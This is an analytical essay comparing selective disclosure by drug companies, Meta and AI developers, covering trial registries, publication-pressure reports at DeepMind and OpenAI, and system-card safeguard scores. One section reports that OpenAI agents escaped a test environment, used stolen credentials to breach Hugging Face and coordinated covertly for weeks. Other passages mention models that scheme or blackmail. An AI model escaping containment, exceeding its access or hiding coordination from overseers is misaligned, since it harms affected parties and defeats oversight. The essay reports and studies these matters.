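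GSK's register also helped fill gaps in what the FDA had made public. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the agency's files on six widely prescribed antidepressants. The files lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the data for four of the nine on the register. The FDA files were the best record in medicine of which trials had been run, but they also left out trials that companies ran after a drug's approval.

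In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), the charges included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The government also alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article on Study 329. The $3 billion also settled other matters.

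Le Noury and colleagues published their reanalysis three years later. They found no benefit from paroxetine and more suicidal thoughts and behavior among the adolescents who took it. The finding about suicidality depended partly on how researchers had labeled the side effects. As *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains, the team had access to the original case report forms for 34% of the participants. They concluded that the first analysis had miscategorized some events, for example by recording "mood lability" instead of suicidality, a problem that a published table of side effects would not have revealed.

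Two members of the reanalysis team declared conflicts of interest. One had served as an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid the other to analyze company documents in a class action over Study 329. The original authors called the reanalysis "pejorative and wrong" and defended their work by the research standards of the time, according to Quartz's *Science said a popular antidepressant was safe for teens*. GSK told Quartz that the reanalysis did not affect patient safety because the increased risk of suicidality was already widely known. The conflicts are a reason to look closely at judgments such as the relabeling of side effects. They matter less for the finding that paroxetine had no benefit, since the FDA's reviewer had reached the same conclusion 13 years earlier.

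The journal left the article unmarked until September 2025, when it added an expression of concern, a notice that others have questioned a paper. By then researchers had cited the article 451 times, sometimes approvingly. The notice followed a lawsuit seeking a court-ordered retraction, filed by George Murgatroyd, an attorney who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reported in April that a judge had dismissed the case while the journal's own review was still open.

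### Registries and reporting laws

A trial registry makes some of the FDA's information about trials public. Researchers register a trial's design and primary outcome before the results are known, so others can notice if the results are never published or the primary outcome changes. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first.

In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would accept a trial only if its researchers had registered it in advance. In 2005 registrations rose 73% within five months, according to a 2022 update by Turner and colleagues. A US law of 2007 then required registration for many trials and added a public database of results. The journals' rule gave companies little reason to register trials they never meant to submit to a journal, but the law could cover those trials too.

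Compliance has been poor. The update attributes this partly to a lack of political will, which had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. Many journals that require registration still publish trials registered late or not at all. Late registration defeats much of the purpose, because researchers who have already seen their data can register whichever outcome looks best.

In the update, Turner and colleagues also compared the 74 older trials with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of the newer trials positive, and all 15 of these appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs, by a slightly different count from the one in the 2008 paper. The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, or from 32% to about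 21% of the true figure. The exaggeration disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Of the eight negative trials that were not published as negative, six were never published in a journal. Five of those six tested vilazodone, whose two positive trials were both published. The remaining two of the eight tested desvenlafaxine and were published together in a single article that combined their data. The article replaced the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, and the combined result became significant. It did not report until the fifth page of its results section that neither trial had succeeded on its own.

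In the paper's list of trials, all 22 with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one did not. This suggests that registration made a difference, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so the pattern may mostly reflect how that drug's sponsors behaved. The desvenlafaxine trials also show that a registry number doesn't guarantee an honest article. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

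### The fall in positive heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin found a much larger change, though in a different kind of trial. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for preventing or treating heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 on, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

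Unpublished trials are an unlikely explanation, because researchers published 88% of the trials in the analysis, and nearly all trials of this size reach a journal. Kaplan and Irvin instead suspected outcome switching, which was easier before registration. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success.

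Registration is a plausible explanation for the fall, but the figures don't prove it. None of the trials were registered before 2000 and all of them were afterward, so anything else that changed around then could also have caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed. They say their study can't establish a cause, and it covered only 55 trials.

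The dates raise another doubt. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, even if the trial had already begun. By their list, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers can't have registered the primary outcomes of those trials there at the start, although registering midway could still have stopped them from changing the outcomes once they saw the results.

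Deaths from any cause offer a rough check on outcome switching, because researchers can't easily redefine death to get a better result. Before 2000, five of the 24 trials that reported total mortality found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of 25 afterward. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. If the decline is real, though, outcome switching can't easily explain it, and some of the fall in positive results probably came from treatments adding less benefit than they used to. A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, but the institute's large trials don't allow this because all of those after 2000 were registered.

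## How far the comparison with drug trials holds

AI developers have the same conflict of interest as drug companies because they test their own products, control the data and gain from good results. But AI safety tests differ from drug trials in several ways. Some of these differences make selective disclosure more likely, while others mainly make it harder to measure.

### Differences that make selection harder to measure

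Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to measure selective publication of antidepressant trials years later. Nobody can do the same for AI developers, because no regulator receives the results of every safety test they run. A company may also withhold failures more readily if it knows that nobody can check, though many failed drug trials went unpublished even when the FDA had the results.

The lack of an equivalent to the FDA also makes selective disclosure more harmful in AI. The FDA knew about the failed trials when it decided whether to approve a drug, so the journals misled mainly doctors and patients. Officials who regulate AI depend largely on what developers publish or agree to show them, so selective disclosure can mislead them too. But a drug company needs successful trials before it can sell a drug, while a developer can usually release a model without proving that any particular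 safeguard works. A developer therefore loses less from a failed test and has less reason to hide one.

Drug trials are also easier to count. Each one has a protocol, a start date, an ethics committee's approval and patients who know they took part. In AI safety research, one researcher may train a model overnight, change a setting and train it again, and it is unclear whether that is one experiment or two. People would have to agree on what counts as an experiment before anyone could work out what share went unpublished. This ambiguity may also make selective disclosure slightly more likely, because a researcher can sincerely regard the failed runs as debugging and only the successful one as the experiment.

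Developers replace their models within months, which makes old claims hard to check. Paroxetine was the same molecule in 2015 as in 1994, so Le Noury and colleagues could reanalyze a trial from the 1990s and reach a conclusion that still mattered to patients. If an outside team needed two years to get a developer's data on a probe, the developer would probably have retired the model and could reply that the new version works better. Rapid replacement also gives staff an honest reason to abandon a half-written paper about a failure, since few people want to read about a model they can no longer use.

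### Differences that make selection more likely

Study 329 at least had a protocol that fixed its primary outcomes in advance. AI safety has no standard outcome, so a team testing a safeguard can choose among many measures after seeing the scores. This makes outcome switching easier. It is also harder to detect, because readers usually have no protocol to compare with the paper.

Safety experiments also cost much less than drug trials. Turner and colleagues studied 12 antidepressants, with about six trials each. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has a 26% chance of passing at least one of six independent tests and a 99% chance of passing at least one of 100. Few drug companies could afford 100 trials of one drug, but a developer can easily run 100 automated tests of a safeguard, revising it a little each time. Low costs also make this problem easier to fix,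 because the developer could just as easily retest the winning version on new prompts.

Some details of a failed safeguard are dangerous to publish, which is rarely true of a failed drug. This gives developers a legitimate reason for secrecy that applies mostly to bad news, which makes selective disclosure more likely. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company is protecting the public or its reputation, because it may withhold the same details for either reason.

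Developers publish much of the alarming research on their own models, so this kind of bad news is less likely to stay hidden. The equivalent in medicine would be a drug company publicizing its own experiments on how its antidepressant could make patients suicidal. The incentives described earlier suggest that this openness may not extend to safeguards that fail. The openness also makes selective disclosure harder to measure. The FDA could label a drug trial positive or negative, but a paper about a model that blackmails people may be bad news for its developer or what the developer hoped to find.

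### Social media companies

Social media companies are a closer comparison than drug companies. They constantly revise their software, test changes cheaply, and don't have to give a regulator all the results. Meta is both a social media company and an AI developer.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies already distort research on their products. The companies' scientists usually sign nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Journals in the field don't typically require researchers to register trials, even trials of a product's effects on health, and they routinely waive the ethics approval that would leave a record of each study.

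In the example most like an AI safety method, Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech dropped substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook had banned them in response to a surge in hate speech during protests in 2020. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms around that time, so it might have dropped on Facebook without the bans.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't know of any published research by Facebook on an intervention that failed or made things worse, although the company has had a problem with hate speech since it began. They think the ban was more likely the first attempt that produced good results than the first attempt of any kind. They had no list of what Facebook had tried, so they could only infer selection, not measure it. The inference is plausible, but Facebook may also have published no failures because it rarely publishes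 anything about its interventions.

They also point out that Meta's researchers have used different standards for benefits and harms. One paper on well-being counted a benefit as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. Studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, corrected for the number of outcomes tested. This is good practice, but it changed one result, a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. Both figures are below the 0.1 limit used for well-being.

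This is weak evidence that Meta chose its standards to suit itself. The well-being paper came out in 2010 and the paper on votes in 2024, and social scientists became much more careful about multiple tests during that time. A fairer comparison would use studies of benefits and harms from the same years.

Meta and the academics had preregistered the election research, and they cited this as assurance that they hadn't hidden results. However, one of the studies disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research, and reviewers assessed the work without knowing about them. An AI developer would do something similar if it tested a new training method while a filter it hadn't disclosed blocked some of the attacks.

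### The allegations about Meta's research on children

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate committee about the company's virtual reality products. Sattizahn said that his team had found underage users in Germany facing demands for sex acts and nude photos, and that "Meta demanded that we erase any evidence" (Roll Call, 2025). Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that, according to the whistleblowers, Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. That advice would have kept unfavorable results from being produced, rather than hiding existing ones. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes court documents in which Meta likewise rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

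Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline, and said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A spokeswoman also said that the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, rejected this reply, and Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, called Meta's responses "dishonest, at best". US law restricts the collection of data from young children without their parents' consent, so privacy is a real concern, but a company can usually remove identifying details and still keep a record of what happened.

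Another allegation comes from a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other companies. In 2020, Meta and the research firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook, in a project called Project Mercury. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Meta scandal* (2025), which relayed a Reuters report. The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the project because of these findings, and that it told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) adds that one employee privately defended the conclusions, while another compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done.

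Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed (The Jakarta Post, 2025). The method may well have had flaws. For example, people who quit Facebook for a study know they have quit, and some may report feeling better because they expect to. To decide whether this was selective disclosure, an investigator would need to know whether Meta would also have stopped the study if people had felt worse without Facebook.

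Four states took Meta to trial in August 2026, accusing it of hiding harm to children from the public. Former executive Arturo Béjar testified that engineers had ideas for protecting young users from content about eating disorders, but that what remained after review was "a little pebble that didn't make a difference" (Associated Press, *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability*, 2026). Meta's lawyer said he would focus on the company's work to make its platforms safer and to share information with the public.

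The trial also drew attention to an Instagram safety feature that reminds young users to take a break. About two teenagers in a thousand used it, and a former Meta data scientist testified that the company had rejected a proposal to turn it on by default (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected to the emphasis on low usage (Associated Press, 2026, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*). An AI developer could similarly announce a safeguard without mentioning how few customers turn it on.

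The trial ended without a verdict. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, while denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal documents, but one researcher quoted in the article expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

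Much of what outsiders know about this research comes from leaks and from legal discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit obtain documents from the other. EPIC, a privacy organization, says the states relied heavily on internal research and communications they obtained this way. The FDA's files included successful drug trials as well as unsuccessful ones, but whistleblowers and lawyers look for the most damaging documents. So even if every allegation is true, outsiders can't tell what share of its unfavorable results Meta withheld.

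The allegations also mostly concern harm from Meta's products, not failed safety methods. Evidence that Instagram harms teenagers has no obvious benefit for Meta, but evidence that a model can scheme may make its developer look important and responsible. AI developers may therefore be more willing than social media companies to publish this kind of research.

### The academic baseline

Academics with nothing to sell also publish selectively. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. They used language models to classify the findings in each abstract and checked the models' accuracy against answers that experts had agreed on. Among articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% of abstracts reported only null results, and more than 90% reported at least one significant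 result.

As a rough calculation, if half of all studies produced only null results but these made up 2% of published studies, a study with a significant result would be 49 times as likely to be published as one without. If a fifth of all studies produced only null results, it would be about 12 times as likely. Briggs and colleagues use a more careful model and conclude that significant results are at least 10 times as likely to be published, and perhaps 100 times.

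These figures reflect the choices of both researchers and journals, which the data can't separate. They also reflect cases in which researchers published a null result but left it out of the abstract. Briggs and colleagues cite a study of confidential journal submission records that found signs of selection before peer review and little further effect from peer review itself. Preregistered studies and experiments reported null or mixed findings somewhat more often, but the pattern otherwise held across subfields, journals, methods and years.

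A long list of successes from an AI developer is therefore poor evidence of a commercial motive, because a university department might have a similar list. Readers will still overrate the methods on the developer's list, whether the company hid the failures to protect sales or its researchers never got around to writing them up. But the right remedy depends on the cause, because an outlet for short reports would do little about managers who block damaging results.

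Developers should be judged by whether commercial interest adds to the selection already common in academia. The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies had favorable results more often than others, which is some reason to expect that it does. But the effect would be hard to detect by counting how many papers report success. Suppose 2% of academic papers report only null results, and commercial interest makes developers twice as selective, so that about 1% of their papers do. Among 200 papers from each group, about four from academics and two from developers would report only null results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

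The baseline for AI research may also differ. Political scientists rely on significance tests much more than AI researchers do, and many AI academics have their own ties to industry. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. These ties aren't always visible in papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's list of those it had funded, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Anyone comparing developers with "independent" researchers would first have to check who had paid those researchers.

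A better comparison would measure how much a method's reported benefit shrinks when others test it. If commercial interest adds to the selection of favorable results, the benefits developers report should shrink more than those academics report for similar methods and sample sizes.

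## Reports that developers held back unfavorable findings

Retests can suggest that a company publishes selectively, but outsiders usually learn about a particular withheld paper only if an insider discloses it. Current and former staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their employers decide what to publish, either to journalists or in public posts. Some say outright that unflattering work is hard to publish, though most of that work wasn't about safety methods.

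### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

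The six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, discussed earlier, isn't necessarily selective. The reluctance over Gemini is, if the three researchers are right.

The research that Google DeepMind reportedly withheld may have had little to do with safety. The excerpt mentions only papers that put Gemini in a negative light, and Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* describes them as showing "weaker performance" by Google's models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, however, summarizes the same newspaper report as covering both capabilities and safety. A finding that Gemini is worse than a rival at mathematics would embarrass Google but have no bearing on whether a safety method works. The summaries don't show whether any of the papers contained a finding that would matter a great deal for safety, such as that Gemini's safeguards let through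 more attacks than a rival's.

Google DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News. A paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses would have made Gemini look better by comparison, so a wish to hide bad news about itself seems not to fully explain the company's decision. Managers may have worried that OpenAI would publish Gemini's weaknesses in return. The decision deprived outsiders of information about flaws in a widely used product.

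Other complaints in the newspaper's report were about the company withholding successes. One current researcher could not imagine it now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) likewise reports that the sources said the changes were meant to protect the company's edge. The startup executive in its headline reacted with alarm to the newspaper's report but added no evidence of her own.

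These summaries leave out any reply the company gave. They also don't name the papers, so outsiders can't check what was in them or whether they had other faults. Google DeepMind has since published some unflattering safety findings, such as its researchers' admission that their probes do little against attackers who adapt. The three people's similar accounts are reasonable evidence that the company was reluctant to publish unfavorable findings, but none of them described a ban.

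### OpenAI's research on the economy

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The magazine relied on four sources close to the situation, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of such findings.

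At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed the complaints in a message to staff that WIRED saw. He did not object to discussing hard subjects but argued that OpenAI, as the company putting AI into the world, is "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

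Neither reply settles the question. A larger team can publish more papers and still withhold unfavorable ones. Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company that can act on the problems it finds, but in practice it could mean that the company can publish good findings at once but must hold bad ones until it has a plan to deal with them. A former OpenAI policy researcher made almost the same complaint about publishing problems without solutions.

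The reporting lines also create a conflict of interest. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control in politics and business. An executive responsible for the company's reputation therefore oversees the team whose findings could hurt it. This doesn't prove that Lehane stopped any findings from being published.

Chatterji's team did publish a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Withholding an equally careful study that showed large job losses would be a clear case of selective disclosure by OpenAI, but eWeek and Gizmodo don't identify such a study in their accounts of WIRED's report. They describe several people who felt that negative findings were unwelcome, and the team may never have finished the studies OpenAI would have disliked most.

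The findings also concerned AI's effects on the economy, not safety methods. The case is relevant mainly because it suggests how OpenAI treats bad news in general, but a company may well be more nervous about job losses, which worry voters and politicians, than about a failed training method that few people have heard of.

### Earlier complaints at OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had most recently led a team preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage had complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research.

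Brundage's words, as Gizmodo quotes them, are milder. He wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, with so many people reviewing its output from different angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". His complaint is about topics rather than results, and heavy review might delay a reassuring paper on a sensitive topic as long as an alarming one. But Brundage listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people who had commented on drafts of his post, so he may have chosen his words diplomatically.

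OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from Brundage's independent work, but didn't answer the complaint. The company also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

Meyer also recalls that Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. The paper was already public, so OpenAI withheld nothing, but a rebuke like that could make employees more careful about what they write.

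By then, many of the people who might have written such papers had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on AGI safety remained. Departures on that scale would reduce the number of papers whether or not anyone screened the results. They could still introduce some bias, because colleagues who inherit unfinished projects will probably finish the promising ones first.

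### Conflicting testimony about safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research* contains the accounts that come closest to safety methods. They conflict most sharply over whether OpenAI discouraged publication of research on threats to human survival. Calvin French-Owen's and Leo Gao's statements about how much safety work the company publishes are compatible, as explained earlier.

Gao had never met resistance to publishing research that draws attention to those threats, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had met it "in a few different projects and contexts". Gao did not dispute Adler's account, and acknowledged being unusually willing to ignore incentives, so an average colleague doing the same work might feel more pressure. Gao had also heard from trusted people about what were probably real cases of OpenAI blocking such publications. This concession is significant because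 Gao was defending the company's record, but it is secondhand and gives no details.

Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, was mostly free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, so this may be weak evidence about the company today. The same person said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help researchers at companies in the same area but leaves out most of the public.

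Adler's account is the best evidence of pressure from a named person, but it does not show what the pressure achieved. Adler may have published the papers anyway, perhaps with softer wording. It is also unclear whether the pressure depended on results. Managers who want to avoid the topic of human extinction might object almost as much to a paper showing that a safeguard against catastrophe works as to one showing that it fails.

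Two unnamed researchers at Anthropic gave more favorable accounts when the essayist asked them, one in late 2023 and the other in 2025. Both described broad freedom to publish. The first conversation gave the essayist the impression that Anthropic decides case by case, weighing the benefit of a publication against the danger of misuse and the commercial cost, with more weight on publishing.

These interviews are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. The author chose whom to ask, and the Anthropic researchers were a prominent employee and a lead researcher, who may get approval more easily than junior staff. Much of the criticism of OpenAI came from people who had left. Current employees have reason to be tactful. Former employees can speak more freely, but some left because they were unhappy. A fair comparison would require anonymous answers to the same questions from a random sample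 of current and former staff at each company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on October 1, 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated at OpenAI's request.

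OpenAI said the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

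The three gave different reasons. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company objected to her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, without success. They say that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

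Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehavior. The letter says that Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking a story about less monitorable model designs to The Information, a technology news site.

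Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to punish carelessness with confidential information, and each of the three benefits from describing the events favorably. OpenAI benefits from not appearing to punish openness, and nobody outside can check its account because it has kept the details private.

Even so, the dispute could affect what evaluators learn. Someone investigating an incident at a company needs employees to volunteer information, such as the existence of a log file that nobody asked about. Employees who believe they could lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator will tend to answer only the exact question. Korbak and colleagues also worry that OpenAI will use the firings to justify giving auditors less access, and they ask the company to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to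 an employee's.

But the letter doesn't allege that OpenAI withheld a research result. OpenAI disclosed the most unfavorable finding in the researchers' own field when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, saying the model was "less monitorable". In March, it had also published Korbak's negative results on training documents. The dismissals are a reason for concern because they may make later disclosures less likely, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI has withheld anything so far.

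In a September 9 letter to Altman, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to coordinate for weeks.

The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June, before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. If so, the company knew that its containment had failed and did not disclose this for weeks. An OpenAI employee also told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Of the reports about AI developers described here, this comes closest to a withheld safeguard failure.

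This is still an allegation, and it concerns an incident rather than a test of a safety method. Blumenthal was relaying other people's findings and asking OpenAI to explain them, and he used the letter to argue for his own bill requiring independent audits. The one-week limit may have been meant to finish the audit quickly or protect unrelated data. It would count as selective disclosure if OpenAI chose that week because the other weeks looked worse, or if it would have provided more data had they looked better.

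### Which topics companies publish on

All of this evidence depends on what people are willing to say. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) instead counted published papers. They collected research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics.

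This research made up 18% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,157) and 13% of the universities' (795 of 6,104). But the companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and largely left research on ethics and bias to academics. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

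Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives may explain these gaps, because research on harm from products already in use could hurt sales or invite regulation. But the universities' share was only 6%, and they have no models to sell. Universities may neglect this research for a different reason, since academics seldom get data on how people use commercial models. The companies have that data and still published slightly less, which fits the commercial explanation but is far from proving it.

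A count of published papers can't show which results a company withheld. A company that never studied persuasion and one that ran ten studies and withheld them all would both have zero papers on the topic. The count also excludes system cards, where developers report many of their test results. It is useful for finding neglected topics, where an investigator could start looking for unpublished studies.

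### How strong the evidence is

The accounts vary in how well they support the claim that developers withhold unfavorable findings:

| Evidence | Who provided it | Subject | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's reluctance over Gemini | Three unnamed former researchers | Comparisons with rival models | Moderate |
| OpenAI's economic research | Four unnamed sources and Cunningham's message | Economic harm from AI | Moderate; OpenAI denies it |
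| Resistance to publishing at OpenAI | Adler, and Gao at second hand | Threats to human survival | Moderate on pressure, weak on withheld results |
| Limits on the Hugging Face audit | Press and outside researchers, relayed by Blumenthal | A security incident | Weak unless OpenAI's reasons come out |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | The three researchers | Handling of information | None directly |
| Count of published papers | Strauss and colleagues | Choice of topics | None directly |

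The first three reports deserve some weight together because people at two companies independently described managers who were uncomfortable with unflattering work. They don't show how common this is, since journalists hear mostly from people with complaints, and researchers whose unflattering papers were quickly approved have no reason to contact them.

None of these reports documents a case in which a developer tested a safety method, saw it fail and suppressed the result. Convincing proof would include the test itself and some evidence, such as a manager's message, that the company would have published a success. Critics of the antidepressant paroxetine eventually had both, and lawsuits and whistleblowers have produced internal documents about Meta's research on children. The evidence about AI safety methods consists mostly of general descriptions by staff.

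The lack of a documented case doesn't mean that suppression is rare. Suppose each suppressed failure independently had a 2% chance of reaching the press. If developers suppressed 20 of them, there would be a 67% chance that none had come out. If they suppressed 100, the chance would still be 13%. The chance of a leak is probably lower for a dull failure, such as a new probe that did no better than the old one. Few journalists would print the story, and the researcher who ran the test may never have thought of it as suppressed.

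## What reports on new models include and leave out

Developers publish a system card with most major models, so outsiders can examine the cards without a leak. A company's successive cards often repeat the same tests, so anyone can notice when a test disappears. The cards are the largest regular source of developers' safety results.

### Scores before and after safeguards

Developers can test a model with or without its safeguards, and readers need both scores. Suppose model A usefully answers 80% of questions about building a weapon without its safeguards and 2% with them. Model B lacks most of the relevant knowledge and its safeguards do nothing, so it answers 5% either way. If the developers publish only the scores with safeguards, A looks safer than B, and readers don't learn how much help A would give someone who got around its safeguards. If they publish only the scores without safeguards,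 A looks 16 times as dangerous as B, although it gives less help than B to users who don't get around the safeguards. Comparing each model's two scores also shows that only A's safeguards work.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, reviewed what leading companies published. OpenAI did best because its card for the model o1 gave detailed scores both before and after safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude, without defining the term, and gave no scores for the version it released. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model.

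Bowen and colleagues call publishing only one kind of score "selective reporting". But Google, for example, may have published only scores with safeguards regardless of what the scores without them showed.

The team also tested four models. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that seldom triggered a refusal. They then rewrote some of the questions as 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The team's later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), describes its cutoffs for acceptable risk as arbitrary. The test is also limited because 39 requests about chemistry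 aren't enough to determine how safe a model is.

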